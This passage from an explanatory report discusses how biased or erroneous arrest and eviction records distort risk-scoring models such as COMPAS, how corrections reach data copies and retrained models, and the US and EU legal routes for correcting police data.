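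Such gaps are more plausible for drug offences than for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement has little effect on arrests. A claim of fairness is therefore more credible when it is based on arrests for violent crime than when it is based on all arrests. The analysis leaves out false arrests. If these fell mainly on Black defendants, the problem would be worse, because the records would overstate how often Black defendants reoffend.

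Fogliato and colleagues also used the method to test a common defence of COMPAS. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who were not rearrested were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Some researchers attributed this to a higher rate of rearrest among Black defendants. Fogliato's team assumed that 12 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For most ways of distributing those people among the scores, the gaps in error rates grew instead of disappearing.

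Researchers could run the same analysis on tenant scores trained on eviction filings. The hidden cases would be tenants who fell behind on rent but whose landlords did not sue.

### Recent work on wrong labels

More data can make a model with biased labels look better while its errors persist. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood, where people are more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of rearrest, but wrongly suggests that people there are also more likely to commit crimes. A developer who tests the model only against later arrests will count the change as an improvement.

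In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately added errors to datasets to measure the damage. In some runs they removed people in a disadvantaged group from the training data. In others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They tested every model on data without the added errors and compared how often it recognised people with a favourable outcome in each group.

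In an income dataset, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing 80 percent of the women from the training data raised it only to 0.09. Changing the labels of 20 percent of the high-earning women raised it to 0.21, about as much as removing every woman did. This suggests that collecting more records about a group can be useless or harmful if the labels are biased, although the effect varied between datasets.

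Wrong labels in the COMPAS data did not significantly change the gap between Black and white defendants. The other information in the data was a weak guide to race, so the model couldn't confine its mistakes to Black defendants and also became worse at recognising white defendants with favourable outcomes. The gap can therefore stay stable even when accuracy drops for everyone.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside data. If a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in one group than in another, the first group's labels may contain more noise. This sign may not appear when the errors follow a pattern. For example, if police consistently make more arrests in one neighbourhood, a model can learn to predict those arrests very well. Sensitivity analysis is more useful in that case because it doesn't require anyone to detect the errors first.

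### Getting corrections to copies and models

A correction to a court file reaches the copies held by data brokers, screening companies and other agencies only if each holder learns about the change, finds its copy and replaces it. An update feed, which is a regular list of such changes, works well for new outcomes. Deletions are harder to pass on because a list of new and amended cases doesn't include deleted ones. Either the sender has to include deletion notices, or the recipient has to compare its whole database with the current public file.

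Gromis and colleagues found that many duplicate eviction cases came from small variations in the case number. If a court sends a correction for one version of the number, a company could update that entry and keep reporting the other. A careful company would also search by tenant, address and filing date.

A company can give each copied record an expiry date and delete it then unless it has checked the original again. This works even if the company receives no notice of a correction. If it refreshes its data every 90 days and corrections occur at random times, a wrong entry will survive for 45 days on average after the original is corrected, and 90 at most. A reseller that copies from that company on its own 90-day cycle could keep the error for nearly 180 days. Landlords often decide within a few days, so screening companies would do better to check the court file just before they send a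 report.

Expiry also has drawbacks. Rechecking records takes work, and a record that expires without a check may have been correct. A deletion date is only as reliable as the dates in the file, as CalGang's mistyped years showed.

A trained model has to be corrected separately because it contains numbers calculated from the records, not the records themselves. Deleting a false arrest from the database leaves those numbers unchanged until someone retrains the model. The old model's scores also stay on file until the department recalculates them. PredPol updated daily in Los Angeles, so a deleted burglary would have stopped affecting its predictions the next day. Chicago police once went more than two years without updating scores, so a correction there could have had no effect for that long.

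To retrain a model, a department has to track which records went into each version and who received its scores. Frequent retraining can strengthen a feedback loop unless the department first filters or reweights discovered incidents. *FairSense* lets developers simulate a model that learns from new data and one that stays fixed, to see which becomes less fair over time under different assumptions about its surroundings.

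Even retraining can't undo decisions people have already made. If officers search a driver because of a false alert and find drugs, the alert can be deleted, but the arrest will remain as an accurate record, even though the search that led to it should not have happened.

### Legal routes to correction in policing

A rejected tenant can dispute a screening report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but a person in a police database has weaker rights. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires US federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair, but it lets criminal law enforcement agencies exempt their systems from this requirement. In 2003 the Justice Department exempted the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that officers across the country search for arrest warrants, stolen cars and missing people.

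The department argued that investigators can't know in advance which information will prove accurate or relevant. That argument is reasonable for an informant's tip, which may look worthless until a second witness confirms it, but much weaker for a warrant, because the court that issued it can say whether it is still valid. FBI policy requires agencies to check their entries periodically, but under the exemption, a person harmed by a wrong entry can't invoke the accuracy rule. People can separately challenge their own FBI criminal history, and the bureau passes the challenge to the agency that supplied the information.

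The Supreme Court considered an arrest based on an outdated warrant record in *Herring v. United States* (2009). In 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. The clerk found one in the database, and officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his truck. The warrant had been recalled five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The clerk discovered the mistake within about 15 minutes, too late to stop the search.

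Courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search to discourage police from breaking the rules. The Supreme Court voted five to four to allow the evidence against Herring because the mistake was isolated negligence, which it thought exclusion would do little to deter. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the threat of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

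The majority left room for a different result if police had been reckless in maintaining a warrant system or had knowingly made false entries. An audit like the one at the start of this section could provide evidence of recklessness, since a department that knew 22 percent of its warrants were wrong and did nothing would struggle to argue that another error was isolated. But few defendants have access to such an audit, and departments that never check for errors don't produce one.

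The European Union's AI Act regulates data before a system makes any decision. It requires the data behind high-risk systems to be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to do this in practice, so developers can't be sure which tests would satisfy a regulator.

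These data rules don't yet apply to police systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the act. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include the rules on data quality.

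The act's ban on certain crime predictions has applied since 2 February 2025, and the delay doesn't affect it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online guide to the amendments, confirms that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The ban covers software that relies solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but not software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

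It is unclear how the ban would apply to a system like Chicago's heat list. The ban might cover a score that software calculated automatically from personal data, but a police force could argue that arrests are objective facts and that officers made the final assessment. It is easy to verify that an arrest happened, even when the suspicion behind it was false. The ban doesn't cover software that forecasts burglaries by location, because such software doesn't assess individuals.

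Neither rule helps someone wrongly named on a simple list that officers look up, because the act regulates AI systems. A separate EU directive from 2016 gives people the right to have police correct inaccurate personal data, but police can restrict access to their files to protect an investigation. A person who can't see a file will have trouble showing that it is wrong.
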